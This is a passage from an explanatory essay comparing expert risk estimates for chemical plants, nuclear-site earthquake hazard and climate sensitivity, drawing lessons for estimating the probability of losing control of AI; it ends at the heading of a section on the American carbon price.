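The teams also disagreed when they estimated deaths. Their estimates for the size of accident to expect once in 100,000 years ranged from 20 deaths to 2,000, or from 20 to 200 without the most pessimistic team. The Dutch limit was 10 deaths, so every team that did the calculation would have judged the plant too dangerous for the invented population around it.

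### What the teams had assumed

Some of the spread came from simple disagreements about the plant. For the 8-inch pipe that brings in ammonia, three teams essentially multiplied its length by a standard failure rate.

| Team | Length assumed | Breaks per km per million years | Result: breaks per million years | Result after all three assumed 10 m, in use 8,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
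| Team 4 | 50 m | 100 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Team 1 | 966 m | 98.5 | 95 | 0.9 |
| Team 7 | 1,000 m | 20 | 20 | 0.18 |

The estimates from Teams 1 and 4 first differed by a factor of 19, almost entirely because the teams used different lengths, and agreed once they used the same one. Team 7's estimate was still five times lower because it used a failure rate from a different source. Supporters of a common method would point to the gap that closed, and critics would point to the one that remained.

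The reference accidents made this confusion likely because they came from the team that counted barriers, which only needed to know where a pipe had broken. A team estimating a frequency also needs to know how many metres of pipe could break.

The teams took their failure data from many sources, including handbooks on offshore equipment and records of gas pipeline incidents. Sometimes two teams used the same source but chose different numbers. The teams also disagreed about which causes of failure to include, such as external damage, and whether to count valves and flanges as part of a pipe.

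The teams also differed on what happens after a leak. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean an instant release of everything in it. Others assumed that the inner steel tank would fail but the concrete wall around it would hold, and one team assumed the loss of 40% of the roof. Estimates of the distance at which the gas would still kill about 1% of people ranged from 250 m to 4,755 m. Lauridsen and colleagues rate the definition of the accident as the most important source of uncertainty.

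When a ship's tank spills ammonia onto water, some of it dissolves and some evaporates. The science of such spills was unsettled, and the teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%. Their estimates of the lethal distance in still weather ranged from 65 m to 10 km. But they agreed on how much pressurised ammonia turns to gas as it escapes, which was well understood.

The computer models of how gas spreads were all of a similar type, but analysts had to make choices when feeding the results of one model into the next. For example, if a leak slows and the next model accepts only a constant rate, the analyst has to enter the average, the maximum or something in between. The teams used the same imaginary population but different formulas for how many people a given dose would kill. This difference mattered most far from the plant, where doses are low.

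### What happened when they agreed on some inputs

The organisers then fixed several facts and asked the teams for new frequencies. Every pipe was now 10 m long, three of the pipes were in use for 8,000 hours a year, and the ship and truck made a set number of deliveries. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest, before and after these facts were fixed.

| Accident | Before | After |
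|---|---|---|
| 8-inch supply pipe breaks | 42 | 26 |
| 4-inch transfer pipe breaks | 12 | 19 |
| 10-inch discharge pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 20-inch pipe from refrigerated tank breaks | 100 | 15 |
| 4-inch pipe from pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm fails | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's unloading arm fails | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Refrigerated tank bursts | 100 | 50 |
| Pressurised tank bursts | 26 | 33 |
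| Ship's tank bursts | 250 | 250 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

For the five pipes, the typical ratio (the geometric mean) fell from about 370 to 18. For the other six accidents, it rose from about 390 to 470 because one team multiplied its estimate for the truck's tank by more than 600. Without the tank, the ratio fell from about 470 to 320. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining range as mostly one to two orders of magnitude, with the truck's unloading arm as the exception, but by their figures the truck's tank is also an exception.

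Giving the teams the same facts about the plant therefore greatly reduced disagreement where they had assumed different facts, and did little elsewhere. The biggest improvement was for the 10-inch pipe, which one team had assumed was in use for 20 hours a year and others had assumed was in use all the time. A consultant working for a real operator could have asked how often the pipe was used, so the first round probably overstates how far apart professionals would normally be. Part of the second round's improvement came from correcting this fault in the exercise.

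The narrower range also did not mean that the estimates were closer to the truth. The last section of the supply pipe was 966 m long, but the agreed 10 m was a convention. If the question is how often that whole section will break, team 1's first answer was probably better than the one it later shared with team 4.

The truck's unloading arm is the most useful case for thinking about AI. One team split the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. Published data existed only for the first, so the team had to guess the other three, and its guesses accounted for most of the total. With ten deliveries a year, its revised estimate was one accident in about 4,800 deliveries, while the lowest estimate was one in 67 million. Lauridsen and colleagues call the high figure exceptionally pessimistic, and without it the highest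 estimate would have been about 40 times the lowest. They may be right, but the team also considered causes that others may have left out, and nobody checked the estimates against a count of real deliveries.

ASSURANCE shows that trained people assessing the same plant can differ by orders of magnitude, and that comparing assumptions removes some of the difference. It can't show how large the spread would be for a hazard with no failure records. The pipe estimates converged because the teams had a failure rate per metre to multiply by the pipe's length, and there is no similar rate for loss of control of AI. Even records don't guarantee agreement, since two expert panels on earthquakes had them and still disagreed. An agreed AI risk model would have many inputs like the badly connected flange, and teams could still disagree about those after agreeing on the equivalent of the pipe's length.

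### From recommendations to rules

Lauridsen and colleagues recommended that analysts state their assumptions clearly enough for the authorities to trace them, though they admitted that a complete list is hard to produce. They also wanted very precise definitions of catastrophic accidents and particular care over failure data. They thought that anyone harmonising procedures should first run a benchmark of this kind. *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007) describes the JRC's third exercise, in which national inspectors reviewed one existing analysis and used the same software to present their results.

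The case for going further is partly about fairness. Abrahamsson (2002), in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, found that about twenty Swedish risk analyses used a wide variety of methods and assumptions. If the choice of consultant can change the answer, comparing the result with a legal limit becomes "a fairly arbitrary exercise". Abrahamsson thought it was more reliable to compare two similar options, such as two routes for a road, because similar errors affect both. He argued for separate standards for each industry.

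The Netherlands had already prescribed almost all of its method in writing. RIVM's *Handleiding Risicoberekeningen Bevi* (2018), the official calculation manual from the Dutch public health institute, describes four "coloured books": red for probabilities, yellow for how substances escape and spread, green for their effects on people, and purple for the remaining assumptions and data. RIVM then checked whether consultancies applied the method uniformly.

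*Benchmark risk analysis models* (Ale, Golbach and colleagues, 2002) compared five combinations of method and software on an imaginary plant. The organisers had asked everyone to follow the coloured books, but every participant departed from them somewhere, because their software worked differently, doing so was more practical, or they disagreed in principle. The law did not yet require anyone to follow the books.

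The government then required a single program, SAFETI-NL, and a manual specifying which accidents and failure rates to use. Two consultants who describe a plant the same way should now get practically the same result. This is the strongest common method in any of these cases because it fixes many input values as well as the procedure.

It is much less clear that the results became more accurate. An August 2006 article in the trade magazine Gevaarlijke Lading (2006) warned that the new package would probably produce higher risk values and make compulsory remedial measures more likely. The plants had not changed, so the old figures or the new ones had to be wrong. Everybody would now get the new figures, but that was no evidence that they were right.

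In the title of its 2010 advice, the Dutch advisory council on hazardous substances called prescribed risk calculations a ritual for granting permits. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Milieu* (2011), the government's reply to parliament, the council wanted the method to be more relevant to safety. Any fixed failure rate gives a well-kept tank and a neglected one the same number, so an operator who improves maintenance gets no credit for it.

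Central rules let RIVM correct everyone's calculations at once when it finds a better failure rate. It still revises and explains the rules, most recently in its *Toelichting juli 2025* (2025). But a mistake in the rules also affects everyone's calculations at once, and consultants no longer produce different answers that might draw attention to it.

Countries can also get similar results without a common method. *An international comparison of four quantitative risk assessment approaches* (Gooijer, Cornil and Lenoble, 2011) applied the British, French, Walloon and Dutch methods to the same fictitious plant storing liquefied petroleum gas. The methods were very different but produced similar safety distances. Part of the reason may be that disagreements look smaller when results are expressed as distances, as they did in ASSURANCE.

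Testing the accuracy of the Dutch figures would mean comparing them with what happens at real sites. That is feasible for small leaks from pipes and pumps, but it would take a very long time for large tanks. Several ASSURANCE teams assumed that a pressurised tank bursts once in two million years, and at that rate ten thousand tanks would produce one burst every 200 years.

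## Two earthquake studies of the same reactor sites

Earthquakes are better recorded than ammonia tank bursts, but those strong enough to damage a nuclear plant in the eastern United States are also very rare. In the 1980s, two organisations estimated how often shaking that strong would occur at the same plants. The US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied all 69 sites with operating plants east of the Rocky Mountains for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) studied 56 of them for a group of power companies. According to Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (1994), the NRC had recommended the industry study partly so that it could be compared with Livermore's.

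Both teams used probabilistic seismic hazard analysis and got many of their inputs from panels of experts, including some of the same experts. Yet their average estimates for the same plant sometimes differed by a factor of a hundred.

### The formula both teams used

The method has four steps, which Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, set out in detail. Analysts first draw a map of earthquake sources, which can be known faults or whole areas where an earthquake is equally likely at any point. For each source, they estimate how many earthquakes happen each year, how large the largest could be, and how the rest divide between large and small. They then estimate how hard an earthquake of a given magnitude at a given distance would shake the site. Finally, they add up the contributions of all the sources:

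λ(x) = Σ νᵢ ∬ P(shaking > x | m, r) fᵢ(m) fᵢ(r | m) dr dm

Here λ(x) is the expected number of times a year that the site shakes harder than x, and νᵢ is the yearly number of earthquakes in source i above some minimum magnitude, such as 5. The functions fᵢ(m) and fᵢ(r | m) give the relative frequency of each magnitude m and, for a given magnitude, of each distance r.

In an invented example, a site has a single source that produces one moderate or large earthquake every 100 years. Nine in ten are moderate, and each of these has a 0.1% chance of shaking the site at more than 0.2g, a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. One in ten is large and has a 5% chance. The expected rate of shaking above 0.2g is 0.01 × (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05) per year, or about 59 times in a million years.

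Experts give ranges for the inputs, and analysts can use a Monte Carlo simulation to turn these ranges into a distribution of possible rates for each site. The analysts can then summarise the distribution by its median or mean.

### Similar medians and very different means

According to *Imperfect science* (Hanks 1997), the two studies generally agreed on the medians, but their means at individual sites differed widely, in several cases by a factor of 100 or more. Livermore's estimates were higher. Because the differences had implications for policy, they caused what Budnitz and colleagues call "considerable consternation".

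A mean can be far above the median when the possible values cover several orders of magnitude. If the natural logarithms of the values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median. The mean is 1.8 times the median when one standard deviation is a factor of 3, 14 times when it is a factor of 10, and about 180 times when it is a factor of 25. Two studies with the same median could therefore have means a hundred times apart just because one used much wider ranges.

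A single high estimate can also pull up the mean, as it can in SaferAI's simulation. Suppose four experts expect severe shaking 10 times in a million years and a fifth expects it 1,000 times. The mean is 208 times and the median is 10, so the result depends heavily on how the analysts combine the five answers.

| Rule for combining the five answers | Times in a million years |
|---|---|
| Median | 10 |
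| Geometric mean | 25 |
| Mean, with 20% of the weight for each expert | 208 |
| Mean, with 1% of the weight for the fifth expert | 20 |

An unusually low answer has much less effect on the mean. If the fifth expert had said 0.1 times in a million years, the mean would have been 8.

Livermore had 11 experts on earthquake sources and rates and five on ground motion. It calculated results for all 55 pairs, so one ground motion expert with unusual views affected 11 of them. According to a comment in a US Department of Energy standard, DOE (1992), the distributions departed most from lognormal at some sites exposed to sources with high maximum magnitudes, and Livermore's ground motion expert 5 tended to increase the departure. Analysts also looked at Livermore's results without that expert.

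Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had identified ground motion modelling as the main source of uncertainty in its own 1989 results. EPRI used six teams for the earthquake sources, but a single group of analysts chose its three ground motion models and their weights, so an outlying expert could hardly have dominated that part of the study. The group may also have left out real disagreement, so this doesn't prove that EPRI's lower means were better.

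The choice of rule for combining estimates would matter just as much for AI. Carlsmith's form produced thirteen totals. If "below 0.001%" is counted as 0.001% and "over 77%" as 77%, their mean is about 16%, their median is 3.5% and their geometric mean is about 1%. Leaving out Thorstad's tiny estimate would raise the mean only to 17%, while the three highest estimates account for more than four-fifths of the mean. People who agreed on the six steps but not on how to combine the answers could report any of these averages as the panel's view.

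### What Livermore changed

Livermore's original questionnaires asked for earthquake rates in an awkward form. Seismologists commonly assume that the yearly number N of earthquakes of at least magnitude m follows the Gutenberg–Richter relation:

log₁₀ N = a − bm

Experts gave a value and a range for *a*, and separately for *b*. Sobel explains that uncertainty in *a* and *b* could produce unrealistically high rates for large earthquakes.

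For example, suppose the records show one earthquake of at least magnitude 4 every ten years, and b is somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1. To match the records, a must be 2.6 if b is 0.9, and 3.4 if b is 1.1. The first pair gives one earthquake of at least magnitude 7 every 5,000 years, and the second gives one every 20,000 years. But a computer that draws a and b separately can combine the high a with the low b and get one every 800 years, or combine the low a with the high b and get one every 126,000 years. This widens the range from fourfold to 160-fold without anyone changing their mind, and the highest frequencies have a large effect on the mean.

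In 1992, Livermore interviewed the experts individually and showed them curves based on recorded earthquakes. It then asked each expert directly how many earthquakes they expected at magnitude 3.75 and at the magnitude three-quarters of the way from 3.75 to that expert's best estimate of the maximum. The ground motion experts attended a workshop on recent research and estimated the shaking at particular magnitudes and distances. Livermore combined their answers into one composite model before calculating the hazard.

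The mean hazard at 0.2g fell by a factor of 5 to 30. The new earthquake rates alone reduced it by a factor of about five, while the effect of the new ground motion estimates ranged from no reduction to a factor of ten, depending on the site. The medians also fell at Seabrook and Pilgrim, the two plants for which Sobel plots the old and new results in detail. Experts greatly narrowed their ranges for earthquake rates but hardly changed their preferred values, which is good evidence that Livermore's original way of asking had caused much of the original gap. But the experts also saw newer research and Livermore revised its computer code, so the way of asking wasn't the only thing that changed.

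The revision brought Livermore's results closer to EPRI's, especially at sites on rock and sites with more earthquakes. The largest remaining differences were at sites on soil and sites with few earthquakes. *Comparison of the PSHA results of the 1993-EUS-update and the 1998-TIP studies* still describes the differences between the updated results and EPRI's as substantial.

### Asking for the range of informed opinion

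The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI had meanwhile set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, whose report Budnitz and colleagues published in 1997. The committee concluded that studies disagreed more because of differences in procedure than because of technical differences in earth science. This conclusion is somewhat stronger than its evidence supports, because the committee acknowledged that nobody had fully explained the gap between Livermore and EPRI, and it deliberately didn't investigate either study for past errors.

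It mainly proposed changing the question put to a study's experts. The inputs should represent "the center, the body, and the range" of interpretations that the informed technical community would have if it carried out the study itself. A panel is then a sample of that community. Its members don't have to agree on one model, or even on one probability distribution, as long as they agree that a particular distribution fairly represents the community's views.

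This is easier than agreeing about earthquakes. In the Committee's trial workshops, experts disagreed about which ground motion model they would use if limited to one, but their answers were remarkably similar when they had to divide weight among all the models.

The Committee also distinguished several roles that earlier studies had often confused. A proponent argues for one hypothesis, while an evaluator weighs all the credible hypotheses, including those of rivals. Resource experts contribute specialised knowledge, for instance of a nearby fault. An integrator builds the final distribution and takes responsibility for it. One person can have more than one role during a project, but everyone should know which one that person has at any moment.

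The Committee offered four levels of study:

| Level | How the study finds out what specialists think |
|---|---|
| 1 | An integrator reads the literature and uses their own experience |
| 2 | The integrator also contacts specialists and people with rival hypotheses |
| 3 | The integrator also brings them together to debate |
| 4 | A facilitator leads a panel of evaluators and combines their judgements |

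The choice depends on how complex and contentious a question is, how much it affects the result, what the regulator wants and how much money is available. The largest studies could cost a million dollars or more. At Level 4, evaluators first give their own estimates and uncertainties, then estimate what the wider community would say if it had the same information and the same chance to discuss it.

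The Committee could use that second estimate to handle outliers. It cites an expert in an earlier study who assigned a probability of 1 to earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the Mercalli scale, throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this view 20% of the weight. But if the expert conceded that only one specialist in a hundred shared it, a weight of 1% would represent the community better. In the invented example above, that change reduces the mean from 208 to 20. The Committee expected such changes to be rare, because good discussion should usually make equal weights acceptable.

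A National Academies review panel thought the Committee's most important message was that careful choice of experts and skilful facilitation improve this kind of analysis. That seems right, but the method only measures informed opinion. If the lone expert has noticed something the other 99 missed, a weight of 1% is a mistake, and the procedure won't reveal it.

The selection rules could also make a panel look more united than the field is. A study of Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, allowed its organisers to consider removing an expert who began to argue for one theory to the exclusion of all others. The rule is reasonable because such a person isn't evaluating the alternatives, but removing them may also remove a view that some specialists hold.

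The Committee's test of success was whether separate groups using its method would get results with overlapping uncertainty ranges. Those ranges are so wide that the test is not very demanding.

### One American model and a Swiss dispute

*Central and Eastern United States seismic source characterization for nuclear facilities* describes a Level 3 project that ran from April 2008 to December 2011. EPRI, the Department of Energy and the NRC jointly issued the resulting model of earthquake sources to replace models from the late 1980s. A single official model prevents disagreement between studies that use it, as the prescribed Dutch failure rates do for chemical plants. According to PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants*, the developers of the new earthquake model expected it to give higher probabilities of a given level of shaking than earlier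 models had.

Accepted figures had already changed for other reasons. NRC's *Issue 199* gives a reference value of 1 in 100,000 for the yearly chance that shaking would exceed the design level at 29 plants. Preliminary work by the US Geological Survey in 2004 raised this to 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because of new ground-motion modelling.

Switzerland's nuclear operators completed PEGASOS, a study of the country's plants that used the Committee's most elaborate procedure, Level 4, in 2004, according to the Swiss nuclear regulator, ENSI (2016). The regulator's assessment was mainly positive, but it suggested refinements that could reduce the "substantial spread" of the results (ENSI, *PEGASOS*). The operators then collected more data and used newer science, especially on ground motion, to reduce the uncertainty (Renault, *Approach and challenges for the seismic hazard assessment of nuclear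 power plants*).

The second study, the PEGASOS Refinement Project, ran from 2008 to 2013 with 25 key experts, again at Level 4. swissnuclear (2024), the operators' organisation, says it was meant to produce long-lasting results and give the regulator confidence in the process and the outcome.

The regulator's review team rejected the results. According to the project's response, swissnuclear (2015), the reviewers objected to how the project treated earthquake sources, including their maximum magnitudes, rates and depths, the use of the earthquake catalogue and the assessment of uncertainty. They concluded that the final hazard figures were unsuitable for safety decisions at Swiss nuclear plants. ENSI later published hazard figures from its own "hybrid model", and the operators had to draw up new safety cases.

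Klügel (2016) writes in *Evaluating the results of a site-specific PSHA* that the scientists worked independently of the operators who paid for the studies, and that the regulator reviewed their work as it progressed. This careful process didn't guarantee that the authority using the results would accept the inputs. It did help locate the dispute, because the reviewers' main objections concerned one of the project's five technical parts.

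### How much uncertainty stayed inside the estimates

Even after Livermore improved its elicitation, its distributions remained very wide. The table shows its 1993 estimates of how many times per million years ground acceleration would exceed about a quarter of gravity at four of the plants.

| Plant | 15th percentile | Median | Mean | 85th percentile | 85th divided by 15th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
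| Arkansas | 1.4 | 17 | 73 | 114 | 80 |
| Beaver Valley | 1.0 | 18 | 71 | 123 | 127 |
| Bellefonte | 7.8 | 36 | 79 | 142 | 18 |
| Big Rock Point | 0.4 | 7.5 | 23 | 41 | 116 |

In each distribution, the upper end of the middle 70% is between 18 and 127 times the lower end. For much stronger shaking, at about the acceleration of gravity, it is between about 110 and 5,000 times the lower end. Two studies could use the same rules and publish nearly the same mean while each contained this much uncertainty. Combining experts in this way partly moves disagreement from the gap between studies to the range within each one, and readers who see only the mean will miss it.

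The mean also depends on who takes part. *Precision of Seismic Hazard Evaluations in Central and Eastern North America* (McGuire, 2012) treats this as a problem of precision. It measures the precision of past studies with the bootstrap, which repeatedly recalculates a result from random resamples of the data.

These uncertainties remained even though seismologists had far more relevant data than anyone has on AI catastrophe. Livermore's experts could consult about 300 years of historical records, 30 to 40 years of instrument readings, and recordings of strong shaking in California and weaker shaking in the east. Geologists can also find traces of some prehistoric earthquakes. The Gutenberg–Richter relation let the experts estimate the rate of rare large earthquakes from frequent small ones. Nobody has established a similar relation between the frequency of small AI incidents and the probability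 of losing control of AI.

A longer record would narrow the earthquake estimates further. Budnitz and colleagues imagine having thousands of years of earthquake records and measurements of shaking at a site. Almost all the uncertainty about the model would then disappear, leaving only the randomness of next year's earthquakes.

The Committee's approach also requires a reasonably clear idea of who belongs to the informed community. Seismology has recognised specialists, even if they disagree about particular faults. A panel on AI catastrophe drawn mainly from superforecasters would probably produce a very different distribution from one drawn mainly from AI safety researchers. People would have to agree on whom the panel should represent before they could agree on the informed community's views.

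## Climate sensitivity and the social cost of carbon

In climate research, common methods eventually narrowed the estimate of climate sensitivity but did not keep the estimate of the social cost of carbon stable. Climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Its usual range barely changed for four decades, then shrank by half. The social cost of carbon is the damage, in money, from emitting one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Within a decade, the official US figure fell by more than four-fifths, rose to almost four times its earlier level and then disappeared.

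### The range that lasted forty years

In 1979 a committee of American scientists under the meteorologist Jule Charney put climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. According to Skeptical Science, the range was based largely on the world's first two global climate models, which gave 2 °C and 4 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) raised the lower end to 2 °C in 2007 but returned to Charney's range in 2013.

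Charney's committee gave no probability that the true value lay inside its 1979 range, while the IPCC in 2013 gave the same range a probability of at least 66%. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler, whom Skeptical Science quotes, thinks the 1979 range was far too narrow for what people knew at the time. If he is right, scientists learned a great deal in those decades even though the range did not change.

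More elaborate climate models didn't narrow the range either. Sensitivities ran from 2.1 to 4.7 °C in one generation of models and from 1.8 to 5.6 °C in the next.

### Multiplying three lines of evidence

*An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) began with a single definition of climate sensitivity, because earlier studies had used vague or differing definitions and some of their disagreements were only apparent. The 25 researchers chose the warming implied by the climate's behaviour in the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, halved to represent one doubling. In the models that have run for long enough to compare, this is on average about 6% less than the full long-term warming.

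The underlying physics is a heat balance. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 extra watts per square metre. A warmer planet loses more heat to space, and warming stops when the extra loss matches the extra heat trapped. If *F* is the heat trapped and *k* is the extra heat lost per degree of warming, the sensitivity is

S = F / k

If *k* is 1.3 watts per square metre per degree, *S* is 4 / 1.3, or about 3.1 °C. Scientists know *F* fairly well, so most of the uncertainty in *S* comes from *k*.

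Sherwood and colleagues estimated it in three ways. They added up the effects of processes that strengthen or weaken warming, such as changes in clouds, water vapour and ice, using satellite observations and detailed simulations. They also used the warming since the 19th century, which is hard to interpret because air pollution has cooled the planet by an uncertain amount. Finally, they used ancient climates, including the last ice age. If the world was 5 °C colder then, and ice sheets, dust and lower greenhouse gas concentrations had reduced heating by 8.4 watts per square metre, *k* was about 1.7 and *S* is 2.4 °C, before any correction for differences between cold and warm climates.

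They then combined the results by Bayes' rule. In simplified form,

p(S | all evidence) ∝ p(S | processes) × p(warming since the 19th century | S) × p(ancient climates | S)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is the probability of each sensitivity given the evidence on processes and a prior. Each of the other two measures how well a sensitivity would explain the observations. A value that any one line of evidence makes very improbable stays improbable, however well it fits the others. For instance, if one line showed that *S* was above 3 °C and another that it was between 0 and 4 °C, the two would be compatible, and together they would put *S* between 3 and 4 °C.

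Multiplying the lines of evidence together is only legitimate if they don't share errors. Sherwood and colleagues give the example of a faulty thermometer, where a second reading adds nothing unless it comes from a different kind of thermometer. They checked for possible shared errors and found one that worried them. If climate models are wrong about where the oceans warm most, the process evidence and the historical evidence would both be wrong in the same direction. Allowing for this only slightly widened the 90% range based on those two lines, from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C.

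With all the evidence, the median was 3.1 °C and the 66% range was 2.6 to 3.9 °C, less than half as wide as the IPCC's range of 2013. Most of the narrowing came at the lower end. For the sensitivity to be 1.5 °C or less, all three lines of evidence would have to be misleading, and for largely unrelated reasons.

In 2021 the IPCC adopted a best estimate of 3 °C for climate sensitivity, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C, according to justdean's *Climate Sensitivity*. *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (Marvel and Webb, 2025) explains that the IPCC had only "medium confidence" in the top of the range, largely because the separate lines of evidence didn't all support the same upper limit.

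### How much the prior matters

Researchers had long worried about the effect of priors. In the 2000s, many studies put the chance that sensitivity exceeded 6 °C above 5%. *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?* questioned these estimates, pointing out that every such result needs a prior as well as observations.

Sherwood and colleagues tested this directly. Their main calculation used a prior that treats equal steps in *k* as equally likely, and they repeated it with one that treats equal steps in *S* as equally likely, up to 20 °C. The two priors give very different odds, though both sound neutral. A sensitivity from 2 to 4 °C corresponds to a *k* from 2 down to 1, and a sensitivity from 10 to 20 °C to a *k* from 0.4 down to 0.2. The prior that is uniform in *k* therefore makes the moderate interval five times as likely as the extreme one, and the prior that is uniform in *S* makes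 it one-fifth as likely, so the odds differ by a factor of 25 before any evidence is considered.

| Evidence | Prior even over | Median | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three lines | *k* | 3.1 °C | 2.6–3.9 °C | 2.3–4.7 °C |
| All three lines | *S* | 3.5 °C | 2.8–4.5 °C | 2.4–5.7 °C |
| Without the processes | *k* | 3.1 °C | 2.4–4.1 °C | 2.0–5.2 °C |
| Without the processes | *S* | 3.7 °C | 2.8–5.2 °C | 2.3–6.9 °C |

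With all the evidence, changing the prior moves the median by 0.4 °C and the top of the 90% range by 1 °C. Without the process evidence, the shifts are 0.6 °C and 1.7 °C. The full evidence makes people with either prior nearly certain that the extreme values are wrong, so the difference between their priors matters little. It still matters most at the upper end, and Sherwood and colleagues list the lack of agreement on priors among the main remaining sources of spread. They prefer their own prior because the alternative requires assuming in advance that the separate climate processes tend to cancel out.

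Marvel and Webb, who both worked on the 2020 study, use imaginary experts to show when convergence fails. Two start with different but fairly open views of *k* and reach almost the same answer after seeing the evidence. Another is nearly certain that *k* is 3, which would mean a sensitivity of only 1.3 °C, and hardly changes that view. Marvel and Webb would give every expert the same initial weight, then adjust it according to how probable the expert's prior made the observations. In their example, the nearly certain expert ends up with almost no weight.

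They also stress that the prior isn't the only input that requires judgement. Analysts must also decide what the published evidence shows and which physical model to use to interpret it. Pooling studies of ice-age cooling gives 4.5 to 4.8 °C if they are all assumed to measure exactly the same thing, but 4.8 to 5.9 °C if their results may also differ because of how they were designed. Marvel and Webb want organisers to settle the pooling rule and the physical model, or a weighted list of models, and to ask experts only for their priors. This would be almost exactly the kind of common method that people propose for AI.

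### One method, other inputs

Because the 2020 calculation was public, critics could rerun it. The independent researcher Nicholas Lewis did so with the same basic equations and got a median of 2.16 °C, with a 66% range of 1.75 to 2.7 °C, which barely overlaps the original range. Lewis (2025) breaks down the difference step by step in *Comment on "Opinion"*.

| Change, added to those above it | Median | 90% range |
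|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 3.1 °C | 2.3–4.7 °C |
| New prior and a corrected statistical calculation | 3.2 °C | 2.3–5.05 °C |
| Strength of carbon dioxide, and conversion between measures of warming | 2.8 °C | 1.95–4.35 °C |
| IPCC figures from 2021 for the historical record | 2.6 °C | 1.85–4.1 °C |
| Ice-age evidence | 2.5 °C | 1.7–3.9 °C |
| Evidence from an ancient warm period | 2.4 °C | 1.65–3.65 °C |
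| Climate processes, mainly clouds | 2.2 °C | 1.55–3.3 °C |
| Historical ocean pattern and air pollution | 2.2 °C | 1.55–3.2 °C |

The fall comes from a series of moderate changes to factual inputs, nearly all in the same direction. The prior accounts for none of it. The original team may have leaned too high throughout, or Lewis may lean low throughout, and the table can't show which.

Sherwood and Forest (2024), in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, replied that Lewis had mostly found differences of opinion rather than errors, and blamed his lower result on selective use of evidence about ocean warming patterns and air pollution. Lewis answers that undoing his changes on those two points would move the median by less than 0.05 °C. His arithmetic seems right, though that doesn't show that his other changes are. The dispute is still unusually productive, because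 each side can calculate how much the other's objection would change the estimate.

Other challenges point in both directions. Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, reused the 2020 code with a new correction for where the ice-age oceans had cooled, which lowered the 90% range to 2.1–4.1 °C. James Hansen and colleagues, also using glacial evidence, estimated 4.8 ± 1.2 °C. Myhre, Hodnebrog and Loeb (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, found that models with low sensitivity fail to reproduce the increase since 2001 in the rate at which the planet gains heat, which counts against estimates as low as Lewis's. The behaviour of clouds remains the largest uncertainty, according to CICERO's *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (2025). *Observational constraints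 from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* updates one cloud process within the same Bayesian framework and supports a moderate value.

The dispute isn't over, but Lewis's and Hansen's central estimates, which are near its opposite ends, differ by a factor of about 2.2. That is a small disagreement compared with those about AI risk.

### From a tonne of carbon dioxide to a price

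Economists usually calculate the social cost of carbon with an integrated assessment model, a computer model that links the economy to the climate. The calculation has four steps:

1. Project population, economic growth and emissions, often for centuries.
2. Calculate the warming twice, once with the projected emissions and once with a little extra carbon dioxide. Climate sensitivity is an input here.
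3. Convert both warming paths into losses, such as lower harvests, flooded property and deaths, and take the difference for each year.
4. Discount those yearly differences to present values, add them up and divide by the number of extra tonnes.

Discounting means valuing a future harm at less than the same harm today. At an annual discount rate *r*, a harm of $100 in 100 years has a present value of 100 / (1 + r)¹⁰⁰ dollars.

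| Discount rate | Present value of $100 of harm in 100 years |
|---|---|
| 1.4% | $24.90 |
| 3% | $5.20 |
| 7% | $0.12 |

Two people who agree exactly about the harm can therefore differ by a factor of more than 200 about how much it is worth paying now to prevent it.

The rate itself has parts. A common formula is

r = δ + ηg

Here δ is how much less people's welfare counts just because they live later, *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If our descendants are much richer than we are, a dollar of damage hurts them less.

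Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used 0.1% for δ, 1 for η and 1.3% for growth, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. Stern argued that a person's welfare shouldn't count for less because of their date of birth. He set δ above zero only because humanity might go extinct, and 0.1% a year implies an almost 10% chance of extinction per century. An estimate of catastrophe risk was therefore an input to the price of carbon. William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known models, used 1.5% for δ and 2 for η. With growth of about 2%, this gives 5.5%, close to the return he saw on ordinary investments. He argued that spending money on a project with a lower return would leave future people worse off than investing it elsewhere.

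Stern recommended large, immediate cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus recommended modest cuts that would become steeper over time. In 2007 Nordhaus put discounting like Stern's into his own model, and the model's recommended carbon price for 2015 rose from about $35 to about $360 per ton of carbon (roughly $10 to $98 per ton of carbon dioxide), in 2005 dollars. This one change closed most of the gap between their policies, so the discount rate was clearly the main cause, though Stern's review also estimated greater climate damage.

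### The American figure

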